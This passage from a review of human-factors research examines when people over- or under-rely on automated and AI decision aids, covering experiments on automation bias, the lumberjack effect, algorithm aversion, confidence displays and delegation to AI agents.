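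The difference in identification times is harder to explain. All three aids supplied the same diagnosis, yet students with the execution aid accepted it over seven seconds sooner. They seem to have checked it less thoroughly. For simple and moderately complex faults, the three groups opened about the same share of the necessary readings, well over 90%. For the hardest faults, the execution group completed fewer of the checks than the other two groups. Most of them opened the readings but tended to skip the adjustments. Manzey and colleagues note that these students never had to adjust anything after sending a repair order, and suspect that they carried this habit over to the checking.

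When the aid misdiagnosed the seventh fault, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got it wrong, so the evidence was clear enough for people to diagnose the fault themselves.

Manzey and colleagues had predicted that the execution aid would produce the most errors of this kind, but it produced the fewest. They concluded that the errors did not depend on the degree of automation, but groups of 14 people are too small to establish that. The execution group's error rate was 14 percentage points below the recommendation group's, with a 95% margin of error of about 36 points, so the true difference could be large and in either direction.

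In the fifth block, the students worked without their aids. Those who had used the diagnosis or recommendation aid controlled the oxygen better than they had in the first block, probably because of practice, while those who had used the execution aid did slightly worse. No group became worse at diagnosis, so the only skill that suffered was the one the execution aid had taken over. The evidence for this loss is fairly weak. Manzey and colleagues compared the execution group with the other two combined, and the difference only just reached significance.

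### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 7 had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other 11 had opened all of them but still sent the wrong repair order. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual, even though the readings now contradicted the aid.

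Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the numbers without taking them in, and ran a second experiment to test this. All 88 engineering students in it used the execution aid. The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

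Eleven of the 88 followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much lower. Only one of the 11 knew about all the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway, and he could not explain clearly why.

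Only one of these 11 people therefore fits the description of automation bias as discounting contrary evidence. The other ten had either not opened the contrary evidence or not absorbed it. Telling people to check the aid would not help someone who already opens every reading but does so inattentively. The numbers are small, though, and the students answered the questions after making their decision, so some may have misremembered a reading to fit the diagnosis they had just confirmed.

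The second experiment also tested the effect of earlier experience. The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, it was then right either 5 or 20 times before the critical failure.

| Students who followed the critical wrong diagnosis | After 5 right diagnoses | After 20 right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

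Experiencing a failure reduced the error rate from 9 in 44 to 2 in 44. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, which is a little surprising if one expects people to grow steadily more careless as an aid proves reliable. However, even the longer run lasted only two hours.

An early failure sharply lowered students' ratings of how much they trusted the aid, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. (Trust recovered much faster in Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment, but those aids made mistakes all the time.) Students' checking did not decline as their trust returned. Those who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. A questionnaire at the end of the two hours would not have shown most of the early failure's effect on their behaviour.

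### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The first space capsule experiment was one of them. The researchers expected a higher degree to help more while the automation worked and do more harm when it failed. They called this trade-off the lumberjack effect because the higher the tree, the harder it falls, as Wickens explains in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021).

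Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by result, treating conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 if the orders match, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Then they averaged the taus across experiments:

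| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | *p* (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | <0.001 |
| Main task by hand, after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Secondary tasks, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported. The other results are close to the usual threshold for significance, even with one-tailed tests, which halve the *p*-value of an effect in the predicted direction. An average tau reflects how consistent the direction of an effect is across experiments, not how large the effect is, so a designer can't use the −0.34 to estimate how much longer a plant would be out of control.

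"After a breakdown" means that the automation has stopped and people must do the task by hand, as in the fifth block of the capsule experiment. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice separately, as a sign of poor situation awareness. Their result for failures is therefore evidence that people cope worse after losing a highly automated aid. It is much weaker evidence about whether people follow such an aid's mistakes more often, which is the question that matters for overreliance.

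Onnasch and colleagues also separately analyzed six experiments that compared aids that only inform people with aids that choose an action. The average tau was stronger in these, at +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work by hand after a breakdown. They concluded that work by hand after a breakdown gets much worse once a machine starts to choose actions. But only two of the six experiments had measured such work, the one with the space capsule and an earlier one by the same three researchers. In the capsule experiment, the recommendation aid chose actions with no sign of this loss, which appeared only with the execution aid, one stage later.

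### Losing track of the plant

The proposed mechanism is a loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on in a system. Mica Endsley, who developed the standard account, divides it into noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. Wickens suggests that automation weakens the first two. People look less often at a process that a machine is handling well, so they may not notice when it goes wrong. They also understand and remember a situation less well if they did not choose the actions themselves, a version of the generation effect. The loss is greater if the machine does not show what it is doing or why.

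Wickens illustrates the trade-off with a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts use. Participants moved a load past obstacles using three camera views. They steered by hand, followed an orange line that showed the correct path, or let an autopilot follow the line. After hours of practice with flawless automation and six good trials, the experimenters entered the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. A warning that should have sounded near obstacles also failed. Participants using the autopilot had performed best on routine trials but did worst on this one, while the line alone had brought some benefit with little drawback.

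The evidence for the trade-off is stronger than the evidence that situation awareness explains it. Wickens calls the average loss of awareness weak, though significant, and notes that its correlation with the degree of automation does not establish a cause. The meta-analysis is also partly circular, because researchers can't treat following wrong advice as evidence of poor awareness and then use poor awareness to explain why people followed it. Awareness doesn't explain the fifth block of the capsule experiment very well either. Those students knew they were working without an aid, so lack of practice at controlling the oxygen seems a better explanation.

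A second experiment in Wickens's talk tests awareness more directly. Forty-eight people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring the aircraft into conflict with another one. Half the participants had an extra display that showed altitudes from the side. They answered more questions about the airspace correctly and handled this first failure much better than the others. That fits the mechanism, since the display improved awareness without changing how much the aid did. However, the display also showed the information needed to spot this particular mistake, so one that improved awareness in some other way might have helped less.

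In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke raise the same concern about modern AI aids. They argue that designers who mean to support human analysis often automate it instead, which can turn the decision-maker into a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear control rooms, doubted that any of this applied to such work. In their reply to Kaber, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used anyone but students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They then published *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), which reports their own experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator,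 a replica of a nuclear plant's control room.

The crews carried out operating procedures with a computerised support system. It had a manual version and three increasingly automated ones, and each crew worked with all four. Each scenario began with a test of the pressure relief system, lasting about half an hour, in which 16 pilot valves opened and closed. One pilot valve failed, which left a relief valve stuck open and prevented the automated procedure from continuing. The right response was to close the block valve, a second valve on the same line. The stuck valve caused trouble twice more, first during a disturbance such as a leak and then after the reactor shut down automatically. The scenario had four versions, with different valves and disturbances, so that crews could not simply repeat an earlier solution.

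The degree of automation had no significant effect on the crews' workload or on how quickly or how well they dealt with the problem. Contrary to the lumberjack effect, their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, which accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections:

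- The valve failed, not the aid. A system that helps crews manage faults, and keeps working, might well improve their response to a broken valve.
- The awareness questionnaire asked which plant readings were important. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect. They reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
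- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They accepted that statistical power might have been low, and added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The effects on response time and performance were still far from significant (*p* = 0.78 and 0.70), with a reported power of 0.94. Adding scenarios is a reasonable answer to the fourth objection, but it does not answer the first or the fifth.

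Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the first objection in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Several air accidents involved automation that worked as designed but received false data from a sensor. If those count as automation failures, a stuck valve that halts an automated procedure might count too. They proposed a classification of failures, and the journal published 15 commentaries on it.

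Some commentators reopened the older dispute. Endsley objected that the awareness questionnaire relied on hindsight, since operators filled it in after the scenario. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the stuck valve was a recurring problem that crews had to keep in mind throughout. They added that the questionnaire was developed from an eye-tracking measure that correlated at about 0.5 with an established awareness test. That correlation supports the eye-tracking measure, but it only indirectly supports a questionnaire about which readings matter.

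Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies simulated air traffic control, thought the operators' complaints deserved more weight. Experts often anticipate problems and change how they work before their performance drops, so their opinions may reveal problems that their results don't. Skraaning and Jamieson suggested instead that the operators may have disliked an unfamiliar system. Loft also recommended Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. Skraaning and Jamieson worried that Bayesian results would depend too much on researchers' prior beliefs.

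### Expertise, complexity or a weak test

The nuclear experiment does not show that expertise protects people. Its crews differed from the students in training, teamwork, the complexity of the plant and the kind of failure they faced, and no novices worked through the same scenarios. Other experts have shown the cost that these crews did not. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response. When the information was wrong, pilots with either aid did worse than pilots with none, and the drop from right to wrong information was larger with the aid that made recommendations. Many followed the aid even though the way the aircraft felt contradicted it. (Whether clinical experience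 protects doctors is a question for experiments on medical diagnosis.)

Complex settings may differ from simple ones, but the evidence for that is also thin. Jamieson and Skraaning tabulated the four experiments without student participants. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and had no significant effect in two. Only one of the four had a result for manual work after a breakdown, and it showed no effect. These mixed results could mean that the trade-off disappears in complex work, or that the experiments were too small to detect it.

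The nuclear experiment was a weak test of the lumberjack effect, mainly because the aid never gave wrong advice and nobody measured routine performance. It supports the narrower conclusion that crews with more automated procedures handled a broken valve about as well as crews with less automated ones. Jamieson and Skraaning are still right that designers of nuclear control rooms have little direct evidence that the trade-off applies to their crews. In a better test, the procedure system would recommend a wrong step, and both licensed operators and trained novices would go through the same scenario.

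### Advisor or trigger

The evidence in these experiments for what people were thinking comes mostly from which readings they opened and whether they made a mistake. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used a mathematical model to examine the decision itself more closely. Participants judged whether aircraft were on course to come too close to each other, with no aid, an aid that was right 75% of the time, or one that was right 95% of the time. Correct advice made people more accurate than they were with no aid, and wrong advice made them less accurate. The more reliable aid had larger effects, and people trusted it more.

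The model is an evidence accumulation model. In models of this kind, evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and the person gives the first answer whose evidence reaches a threshold. Researchers estimate the speed of the build-up and the height of the threshold from people's choices and response times.

An aid could enter such a race in two ways. As an advisor, it changes how people process the evidence on the radar screen. As a trigger, its advice counts as evidence in its own right and pushes the recommended answer towards the threshold, whatever the screen shows. Suppose an answer needs 100 points, and the screen supplies 20 points a second for "conflict" and 12 for "no conflict". Without an aid, the person correctly answers "conflict" after 5 seconds. Now the aid wrongly advises "no conflict". If it is a trigger that adds 10 points a second to its own answer, "no conflict"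 wins after about 4.5 seconds. If it is an advisor that makes the person slower to accept contrary evidence, so that "conflict" gains only 15 points a second, the person still answers correctly but takes 6.7 seconds. (Real models add random variation, so the same aircraft can lead to different answers on different occasions.)

People took longer to answer correctly when the aid's advice was wrong than on matching cases without an aid. According to the fitted model, they treated the 75% aid mainly as an advisor but accumulated evidence directly from the advice of the 95% aid. Loft describes this as giving the aid more autonomous influence. "Autonomous" has a different meaning here than in system design, because the person still gave every answer.

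Error rates alone can't separate these processes. Two controllers might each follow wrong advice in a fifth of cases, one after studying the aircraft and abandoning a correct judgement, the other by responding to the advice alone. A clearer account of the aid's weaknesses might help the first controller, but the second needs a reason to look at the screen. The model can also use response times from trials where the aid is right, which helps because a good aid fails so rarely that an experimenter may see only one failure per person, as in the first capsule experiment.

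In the model, people who trusted the aid more also relied more on direct accumulation from its advice. This correlation does not show whether the trust or the reliance came first. The processes are inferred from the model's fit, and a different model might divide the same response times differently. Using a 95% reliable aid as a trigger is not necessarily a mistake if the person cannot tell which cases it gets wrong.

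## Taking advice, adjusting it or handing over the decision

The participants in Loft's experiment saw the aid's advice and then gave every answer themselves. People can also start from a machine's answer and change it a little, or let it replace their own. Experiments on these choices usually offer money for accuracy, so participants earn less if they refuse a better forecaster or follow a worse one.

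### Giving up on a model after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers. They read real applications and predicted how successful each student had become, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Before predicting for the last ten students, participants had to choose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all ten. Each counted prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth earned them $1. The model was free to use, but choosing the less accurate forecaster lowered the average bonus.

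The experimenters varied what people saw before they chose. One group practised on 15 students and learned how far off their own predictions were. A second group saw the model's predictions for 15 students and the true results. A third group practised and saw both their own errors and the model's, and a fourth went straight to the choice.

Most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it. Those who had seen its predictions and the results were much less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know is imperfect, even when it is better than the human alternative.

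Learning that the task is hard can't fully explain why people who saw the model's results turned away from it, because people who had seen only their own errors learned this too and did not turn away. Pride in their own judgement can't fully explain it either, because in another of the five studies, 354 people chose between the model and an anonymous participant, and those who had seen the model perform were again more likely to reject it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

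The all-or-nothing choice makes this an unusually clean test of underreliance. Nobody could follow the model on some students and overrule it on others, so knowing something special about one applicant was of little use. What mattered was who would be more accurate overall, and in all five studies that was the model. (A few individuals may have been better than the model, and they were right to choose themselves.)

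The evidence doesn't support a general dislike of algorithms, despite the name "algorithm aversion". Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. The preference was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate, or when they had experience in forecasting. This is compatible with Dietvorst's findings, since his participants also tended to choose the model until they saw it make mistakes.

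### Permission to change the forecast

Any useful forecasting model will make visible mistakes, so an employer can't avoid aversion by waiting for a perfect one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could alter its output. In the first of three studies, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had scored on a maths test. The experimenters told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and then gave each person one of four arrangements:

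- Use the model's forecasts for all 20 students, with no changes, or don't use them at all.
- Use the model and move any forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or don't use it.
- Use the model and change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, or don't use it.
- See every forecast and give it as much or as little weight as they liked.

The bonus was $5 for an average error of 5 percentiles or less, and it fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles. An average error of 17.5 percentiles would earn $2, while someone who refused the model and was off by 22 would earn $1, so a poor choice did not cost much.

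People were much more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, and they predicted more accurately as a result. In the second study, people who could make only small changes chose the model about as often as people who could make larger ones. In the third, people who could make changes were more satisfied with the process, rated the model more highly and were more willing to use it again.

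Accuracy probably did not improve because people knew which forecasts to correct. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people's adjustments made algorithms' forecasts worse. Limiting adjustments to 10 percentiles limits that damage, and a small loss of accuracy is worthwhile if it persuades someone to start with a better forecast than their own. Letting people adjust forecasts therefore increases their reliance on the model without necessarily making them better at spotting its mistakes. The effect may not be specific to algorithms, because in a supplementary study people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

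### Delegating without seeing the answer

Dietvorst's participants chose once for a whole series of cases. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, let people choose case by case, which shows whether they rely on an AI more when it is more likely to be right. They recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to judge from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

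For each of 40 people in the data, participants gave an answer, received some information about the AI, and then chose either their own answer or the AI's as final. A right final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one lost 2. Delegating to the AI was free, but when the two answers differed, choosing the wrong one left the participant 7 cents worse off than choosing the right one.

Half the participants saw the AI's prediction before deciding whether to hand over the case. The other half had to decide without seeing it, which Zhang and colleagues call blind delegation. This happens outside the laboratory when someone has to assign a task in advance or can't wait for the AI's output.

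Blind delegation is the stricter test of trust because participants don't see the AI's prediction and can go only by how reliable they expect the AI to be. Participants who see the prediction can reject it if it looks implausible, such as a high income for a 19-year-old who works ten hours a week. If it matches their own prediction, they need no trust in the AI to accept it.

In principle, though, a participant with nothing to add to the AI's judgment loses nothing by delegating a decision without seeing the AI's prediction. If the AI is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of case and the participant 65%, such a participant should follow the AI every time. Seeing the prediction helps only if it leads the participant to notice something new about the case.

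### Making people and AI comparable

In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time, so anything that made people follow the AI more would tend to raise their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues wanted a smaller gap between human and AI accuracy, so that using their own judgement would not automatically make people less accurate.

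Participants had 20 practice cases and a table of frequencies to help them. The table might show that 5 in 10 executives and managers earned more than $50,000, and that 2 in 10 people who worked 40 hours a week did. Participants still had to combine eight such clues into one answer.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the AI a harder set of cases than usual. An AI's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own prediction, which for a question with two answers runs from 50% to 100%. They divided that range into five equal bands and drew eight cases from each. The model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, so its expected accuracy on these cases was about 75%, the average of the bands' midpoints, compared with 84% on an ordinary sample. Participants alone averaged 65%, so the AI's expected advantage was only 10 points.

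### What the confidence display changed

Half the participants in each group also saw the AI's confidence, given as a statement that the model was correct, say, 9 times out of 10 on similar people. Zhang and colleagues measured how often people chose the AI's answer. They call this "trust", although it measures reliance.

Without the confidence display, people chose the AI about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high. They seem not to have learned which kinds of case were hard for the AI, even though they received feedback after every case, including the practice cases. The display led people to choose the AI much more often when its confidence was above 80% and slightly less often when it was below 60%, which was the clearest result of the experiment (*p* < 0.001). The pattern was similar whether or not people could see the AI's prediction.

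Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people chose the AI between those who saw its prediction and those who didn't, but the two rates are hard to compare. For people who saw the prediction, the rate includes only cases where they disagreed with the AI, because the program automatically accepted an answer on which both agreed. For people who didn't see it, the rate includes every case, even those where handing over the decision made no difference. The samples were also small, with nine people in each combination of conditions, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

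A third variation gave half the participants a reason to feel superior to the AI. The experimenters trained a second model without marital status, the most informative attribute, and told these participants that they had this information and the AI did not. This did not significantly change how often they chose the AI. Their response was reasonable, because leaving out marital status had lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point.

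### Why accuracy did not rise

People who saw the AI's confidence relied on it more selectively, but their final answers were no more accurate. To see how this can happen, imagine two people who are equally accurate alone and follow the same sensible rule. They accept the AI's answer when its confidence is high and use their own when it is low. The numbers are invented:

| | AI | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
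| Accuracy in 50 cases where the AI's confidence is high | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy in 50 cases where it is low | 60% | 55% | 70% |
| Accuracy alone, over all 100 | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy when following the rule | – | 72.5% | 80% |

Anna and Ben both know exactly when the AI is unreliable. Ben gains from knowing this because he is good at the cases the AI handles badly. Anna does slightly worse than the AI even on those cases, so she would do better to follow it every time.

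Like Anna, the participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, though the difference was smaller in the low-confidence cases. In the high-confidence cases they seldom disagreed with the AI, so following it more often changed few answers. Zhang and colleagues say the human's and the AI's "error boundaries" were aligned, meaning that both tended to be wrong about the same people. They suggest that better calibration would help more if the person knew things the AI did not. Their experiment could not test this, because hiding marital status from the AI gave people too little advantage.

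The study may also have missed a small improvement. The average bonus was $1.16, which implies that about 70% of final answers were right if only the 40 main cases counted. Always following the AI would have made 75% right. Participants like these could therefore have gained about five percentage points from relying on it perfectly, and if a display produced only part of that gain, the effect would be hard to detect with 72 people.

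To delegate well, people also need to know how accurate they are themselves. *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a 2026 paper on AI and learning, cites work by Fügener and colleagues in which people delegated poorly because they misjudged what they knew, while an AI delegated to people efficiently. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that when a program assigns each case to either a human or an AI, it is not enough for both to be calibrated. The program must also identify the cases in which each is better. This becomes harder as the human's expertise grows, and impossible when the human relies on information the program cannot observe.

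### Explanations in place of confidence

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether an explanation could replace a confidence figure. They showed nine new participants the AI's prediction with a bar chart of how much each attribute had pushed it towards a high or a low income. In theory, participants could have inferred the AI's confidence from the chart, because bars that nearly cancel out indicate an uncertain prediction.

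These participants chose the AI about equally often at all levels of AI confidence, as did people given no extra information, and their final answers were no more accurate than that group's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people looked at the longest bars and asked whether they made sense. Marital status often had the longest bar, and it is a sensible reason to predict a high income whether the AI's confidence is 55% or 95%.

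The evidence against explanations is thin. It comes from nine people whom the experimenters recruited separately and compared with two groups of nine from the first experiment, and it covers only one kind of chart. A chart that also showed the total of the bars might have worked better, though it would then have been close to a confidence display.

### Labels that point the wrong way

An AI's stated confidence is useful only if it tracks how often the AI is right. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, examined what happens when it does not. The researchers gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, which was still better than people did alone in a pilot,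 where they solved about 26%. The paper mentions no bonus for right answers or penalty for wrong ones, so following bad advice apparently had no consequence beyond the mistake itself.

Fregosi and colleagues call a puzzle calibrated if right advice was labelled high-confidence or wrong advice was labelled low-confidence. Eight puzzles were calibrated, seven were miscalibrated because the labels were reversed, and the remaining five had medium-confidence labels. Between first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

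Every participant saw both kinds of puzzle, with advice from the same simulated AI, so the experiment did not compare a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one. Calibration normally describes a large set of predictions, but Fregosi and colleagues apply the term to each prediction separately. An AI that is right on nine out of ten predictions made with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, yet by their definition the one wrong prediction is miscalibrated. A participant who followed every high-confidence answer and ignored every low-confidence one would do well on the puzzles with calibrated advice and badly on the others, without judging the advice itself. The experiment therefore shows that people act on confidence labels, and that this helps them when the high-confidence answers happen to be right and the low-confidence ones wrong.

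Misleading confidence labels affected how people used both wrong and correct advice. People who started with the right answer gave it up more often when wrong advice was labelled high-confidence than when it was labelled low-confidence, though they usually kept it in both cases. The effect was larger for correct advice. People who started with a wrong answer accepted correct advice more than half the time when it was labelled high-confidence, but well under half the time when it was labelled low-confidence. Since most first answers were wrong, rejecting correct advice probably did more harm than accepting wrong advice.

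All participants solved the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty could have contributed to the gap between 20 points and 2. Fregosi and colleagues also cite evidence that accurately reporting an AI's confidence is not always best for the user. A 2022 paper by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that exaggerating the confidence can sometimes make people more accurate. That could happen if people give good advice too little weight, but it would also make wrong advice more persuasive.

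### Confidence that takes account of the user's own

Even a perfectly calibrated probability can be hard to combine with a person's own judgment. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 moles a 70% chance of being a melanoma, and 70 of them are. A dermatologist is suspicious of 50 of the moles, of which 45 are melanomas. She is unworried by the other 50, of which 25 are melanomas. The right figure would be 90% for the first group and 50% for the second, but the AI shows 70% for both. She can't tell from that figure how much of what she noticed the AI has already taken into account.

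In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had participants in a large online experiment play a card game with help from an AI. They varied how closely the AI's confidence aligned with the players' confidence in their own predictions. Greater alignment was associated with better use of the AI's help. The researchers also adjusted the AI's confidence so that it was accurate separately at each level of the player's own confidence, a property called multicalibration. For example, if predictions displayed at 70% were right 90% of the time at one level of the player's confidence and 50% of the time at another, the adjusted AI would display 90% and 50% instead. The adjustment increased both the alignment and the benefit that players got from the AI.

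Zhang and colleagues use "alignment" to describe error boundaries, where it is a disadvantage because it leaves the person with nothing to add. Here it describes confidence, and it helps because it makes the two judgements easier to combine. The person's confidence can also stand in for evidence the AI cannot observe, which is part of the difficulty Nalisnick and colleagues identify. A clinic would first have to record how confident its doctors are over many cases, and a doctor's doubts about a mole may be less consistent than a player's doubts about a card.

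### Beliefs carried over from the last task

Many AI systems display no confidence figure, so people have to estimate for themselves how often the system is right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked these estimates as 240 people used one simulated AI to correct grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The experimenters set a different accuracy for each task and recorded 7,200 decisions. On each trial, participants either accepted the AI's output unchanged, which Biswas and colleagues count as delegation, or acted independently.

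People partly carried over their estimates of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. This misled them because the experimenters had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task. In other settings, some carry-over may be sensible, as a carefully built system could be good at several things.

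Within a task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. The rule combines an earlier belief with new evidence, weighting each by its strength. Suppose someone expects an AI to be right 60% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones. They then watch it get 9 out of 10 right. Their new estimate should be 15 out of 20, or 75%. Someone who changed their estimate by half as much would reach only 67.5%.

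Slow updating seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, in which a few mistakes put people off. The two may be compatible, because slow updating concerns what people believe about an algorithm and aversion concerns whether they choose to use it. Dietvorst and colleagues report that people avoided the model even when they recognised that it was more accurate on average, so their estimates of its accuracy can't fully explain their choice. But in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people's estimates were the main predictor of whether they delegated. The setting may explain the different results, because accepting one output commits a person to much less than giving up control of ten forecasts.

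The effect of self-confidence is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, more confident people delegated less than others who had the same beliefs about the AI, but according to the introduction, self-confidence did not predict delegation after accounting for beliefs.

### Players who can mute the machine

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed delegation among people who were good at the task and wanted to win. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and chose teammates from 16 AI agents. The researchers did not manipulate the agents' accuracy or confidence, so the results show how people behaved with these agents but not what caused the behaviour.

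In one part of the game, a moderator read out a question whose clues became gradually easier, and any human or AI player could interrupt to answer. A right answer earned 10 points and the chance to play a bonus question. A wrong interruption lost the team 5 points and its chance to answer that question. Teams could mute an AI between questions, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game. A team that left an AI unmuted was delegating blindly and risked this penalty, because the AI could answer for the team before anyone had seen its answer.

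Muting was often a good idea, since 29.4% of the AIs' interruptions were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the humans'. Gor and colleagues estimated how many points each team would have scored if it had muted at other times. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting, and these teams achieved 79% of the gain they could have made if they had known in advance how every AI would perform. They muted too late in 73% of cases, which is hard to avoid when the only evidence against an AI is the points it has already lost. Another 18% of mutings came too early, by nearly ten questions on average. That looks like algorithm aversion, although the estimates are uncertain because nobody can know whether a human would have answered correctly in a muted AI's place.

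In the bonus questions, teams agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with explanations and confidence figures, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, above the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AIs' answers. The question writers had deliberately targeted weaknesses of both humans and AIs, so these teams had the complementary knowledge that Zhang's participants lacked. Their success fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

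The confidence figures contributed little to this success. When the AIs disagreed, teams that went by confidence alone were right only about half the time. The AIs came from different developers, and 90% confidence from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

Teams rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion, with an overall rate of 1.7%. That figure includes many cases in which at least one AI had confirmed the team's answer. When neither AI agreed with a team that was right, it gave up its answer 12.9% of the time. Teams that were wrong but confident failed to adopt an available right answer in 16.9% of cases, compared with 1.1% for teams that were unsure. (The case counts behind these rates add up to more than the 1,440 decisions the paper reports, so the rates are approximate.)

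Better players may also have been better at deciding when to rely on an AI. In an appendix, Gor and colleagues report a calibration gap of 8% for high-skill players and 22% for low-skill ones, without separating delegating from taking advice. But when they compare teams, those of middling ability had the best balance between overreliance and underreliance on the bonus questions, while some strong teams ignored too much good advice. The only team that lost points by muting its AIs was also a strong one that muted them too readily. With nine teams, one or two unusual ones could produce either pattern.

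## Agents that act: asking first or going ahead

The trivia teams could mute an AI that kept interrupting, but they couldn't take back an answer it had already given. AI agents, programs that carry out steps such as booking a flight or editing a file, pose the same problem. Designers must decide whether an agent should wait for approval before it acts, or go ahead and leave the person to stop it or undo the result. Experimenters have begun to vary whether the agent must wait, but some record only how people feel about the agent and how often they intervene, not whether they catch its mistakes.

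### A shopping assistant that fills the cart

In the experiment behind *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), 72 adults each did three tasks in a mock online shop with an assistant in a chat window. A task took two to four minutes and ended at a checkout page, with no real payment. The researchers varied two things:

- What the assistant did. One version recommended a product and, where relevant, a coupon and a delivery option, and participants did the clicking. The other version put the product in the cart, applied the coupon, chose the delivery and moved on to the checkout page. Participants could undo or edit any of this.
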